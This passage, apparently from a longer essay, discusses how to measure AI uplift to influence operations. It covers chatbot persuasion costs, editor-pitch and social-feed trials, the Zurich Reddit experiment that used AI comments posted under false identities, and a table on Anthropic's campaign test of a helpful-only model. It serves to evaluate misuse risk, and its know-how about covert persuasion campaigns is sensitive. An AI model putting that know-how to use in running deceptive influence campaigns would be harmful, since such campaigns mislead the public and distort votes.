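For an operator with $10,000, the choice of discount determines whether chatbots provide any uplift. If adverts cost $100 per person persuaded, they persuade 100 people and chatbots persuade between 135 and 208, an uplift of 35 to 108. If adverts cost $7 per person, they persuade about 1,400 people, and switching to chatbots would persuade around 1,200 fewer.

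It also seems reasonable to discount the effect of chatbots somewhat. Chen and colleagues noticed that Prolific participants engaged with the chatbot more than people recruited through Meta did, but assumed the same effect for both. Still, people who choose to start a conversation are paying attention, so 1% would be far too harsh. The later experiments in which newer models outperformed elite debaters suggest that a current chatbot would do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

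The split between computing and recruitment costs is less sensitive to these assumptions. Computing cost about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly 99% of the $3.68 was spent on finding someone to talk to. A free model would hardly have lowered the cost, while a model that was twice as persuasive would have halved the cost per persuaded person. Recruitment also limits scale, since only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

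These were open invitations from a university. A covert operator would pay for fake accounts instead, lose some of them to platform bans, and might find people more or less willing to talk to a supposed neighbour. An estimate for the port firm would need comparable costs for a covert operation, but no one has published them.

### Smaller tests based on real operations

Takedown reports describe much of the work operators want done, such as translating brochures and preparing pitches to editors. Researchers could sample these tasks and have people complete them with the new model, with a downloaded model and with no model. Graders who don't know which was used would decide whether each result is usable. If translation takes a firm 20 hours a week without AI, 3 hours with a downloaded model and 2 with the new one, the new model's uplift is 1 hour a week.

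This would be inexpensive and realistic, but it would have the same selection bias as takedown reports. It also wouldn't measure whether the finished work reaches anyone. To measure that, researchers could test the steps where real operations tend to fail.

Placing articles in established outlets is a good step to test because several operations relied on it for reach. Researchers could pay editors who agree to the test to judge article pitches, some by freelancers and some by a model, without publishing anything. If editors accepted 6% of the freelancers' pitches and 9% of the model's, the port firm's reach through newspapers might rise by half. Detecting that difference would take about 1,200 pitches per group. Editors who know about the test may also check sources more carefully than usual.

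To test how people respond to a campaign's posts, researchers could recruit volunteers to use a research app with a realistic social media feed for a month, telling them that some posts might come from a mock campaign. Unlike a survey experiment, this would let participants scroll past a post, so researchers could measure attention as well as persuasion. It would not show whether a real platform would have put the post in anyone's feed, because the researchers would put it there themselves.

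Lasting effects are harder to study because researchers should tell participants afterwards which posts were fake, and doing so is likely to undo some of the change they want to measure. Waiting a month to tell them would solve the measurement problem but leave them misled for longer. Using an invented dispute or a trivial topic would reduce the harm, but people may also give up beliefs about such topics more easily.

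### Checking old scores against later operations

The most direct test of laboratory scores is to record each model's score today and, a year or two later, compare the scores with how far operations that used each model have spread.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between models' laboratory scores and operations' outcomes, a study needs about 85 independent operations. With the 18 operations compared earlier, it could reliably detect only a correlation above about 0.6. Even 85 might be too few, because operators differ in budget, audience and skill, and takedown reports seldom identify the model version that wrote a particular post. Operators with good distribution might also choose better models, which would make the models look more effective than they are.

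Studying a sudden change within one operation avoids some of these problems. Wack and colleagues did this with DC Weekly's switch to AI, although they could not rule out other changes at the site. Bans could provide the same kind of evidence by showing what happens when an operation loses a model. Claude was easy to replace if the LKM news sites kept publishing at the same rate after Anthropic banned the operator, but not if their output fell by half and stayed there. Anthropic shares what it finds with other companies, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of losing the model from that of losing accounts on X.

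### What researchers may do to the public

Secretly running an influence operation on real people would answer more of these questions than any closed trial. Researchers at the University of Zurich did something close to this between November 2024 and March 2025, when they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView without telling its users. Some of the accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

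The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, and many users were angry that nobody had asked for their consent. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results. A draft had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments on the forum.

Even without the ethical problem, that ratio would not measure uplift. It compares a model with the average unpaid user, who may have spent two minutes on a reply, while the port firm would otherwise use a paid writer or another model. The experiment was more realistic than a study with consent, because its readers did not know anyone was testing them. For the same reason, people may have offered sympathy or personal stories to someone who did not exist.

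In the large chatbot experiments of 2025, participants knew that they were talking to an AI and received a full explanation afterwards, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The researchers also randomly chose which side the chatbot would argue for, so that the experiments would not push opinion in one direction overall.

Choosing the direction at random is a sensible protection, but it may not be enough shortly before a vote. If 401 people can decide the port referendum, an experiment with thousands of residents could change the result by chance. Researchers would do better to use an invented dispute or wait until after the vote.

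### What to report with a score

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests checking that a trial's main claim fits into one sentence that names the people and task, the access to AI, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison and the period. For the imagined trial, the sentence might read: "Among 40 freelance marketing teams campaigning on an invented dispute, two weeks' access to the new model raised the share of users whose views had changed a month later by 1 percentage point (95% interval: −4 to 6), compared with access to downloaded models." The interval shows that the result is compatible with no uplift and with quite a lot.

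The table applies the same questions to the biology trial and to Anthropic's campaign test of Mythos 5.1.

| Question | Biology trial | Campaign test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who used the model? | 77 novices | Nobody, because the model worked alone |
| Which version? | Leading models of mid-2025 without their safety filters | Helpful-only Mythos 5.1 |
| Compared with what? | 76 novices with internet access but no language models | Other Claude models |
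| What was the outcome? | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Points out of 32 on a list of success criteria |
| How uncertain is it? | 0.24 to 2.62 times the comparison group's success rate | Median of eight runs, with no published spread |
| Over what period? | Eight weeks | Simulated time |

Anthropic's test was not a trial of human operators, so some of its entries in this table look odd. The third row matters to anyone who uses the score to estimate risk, because a comparison with other Claude models shows that Mythos 5.1 is better at the simulated campaign, but not what the port firm would gain over its four freelancers or a downloaded model.

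A report on an influence test should also include details that the general guidelines don't cover. It should separate how often the model complied from how well it did when it complied, as Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend. It should give the language, the kind of audience, and whether the audience was made up of people or simulated users. If the score feeds into an estimate of real-world effects, the report should show how the estimate changes under other reasonable assumptions, as with the discount for adverts.

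Developers have good reasons not to publish every prompt, because a detailed test of an influence operation is also a partial guide to running one. But secrecy can also hide basic facts. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers' reports often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Developers can publish the time limit, the comparison and the number of participants without helping an operator, and let an outside auditor check the rest.
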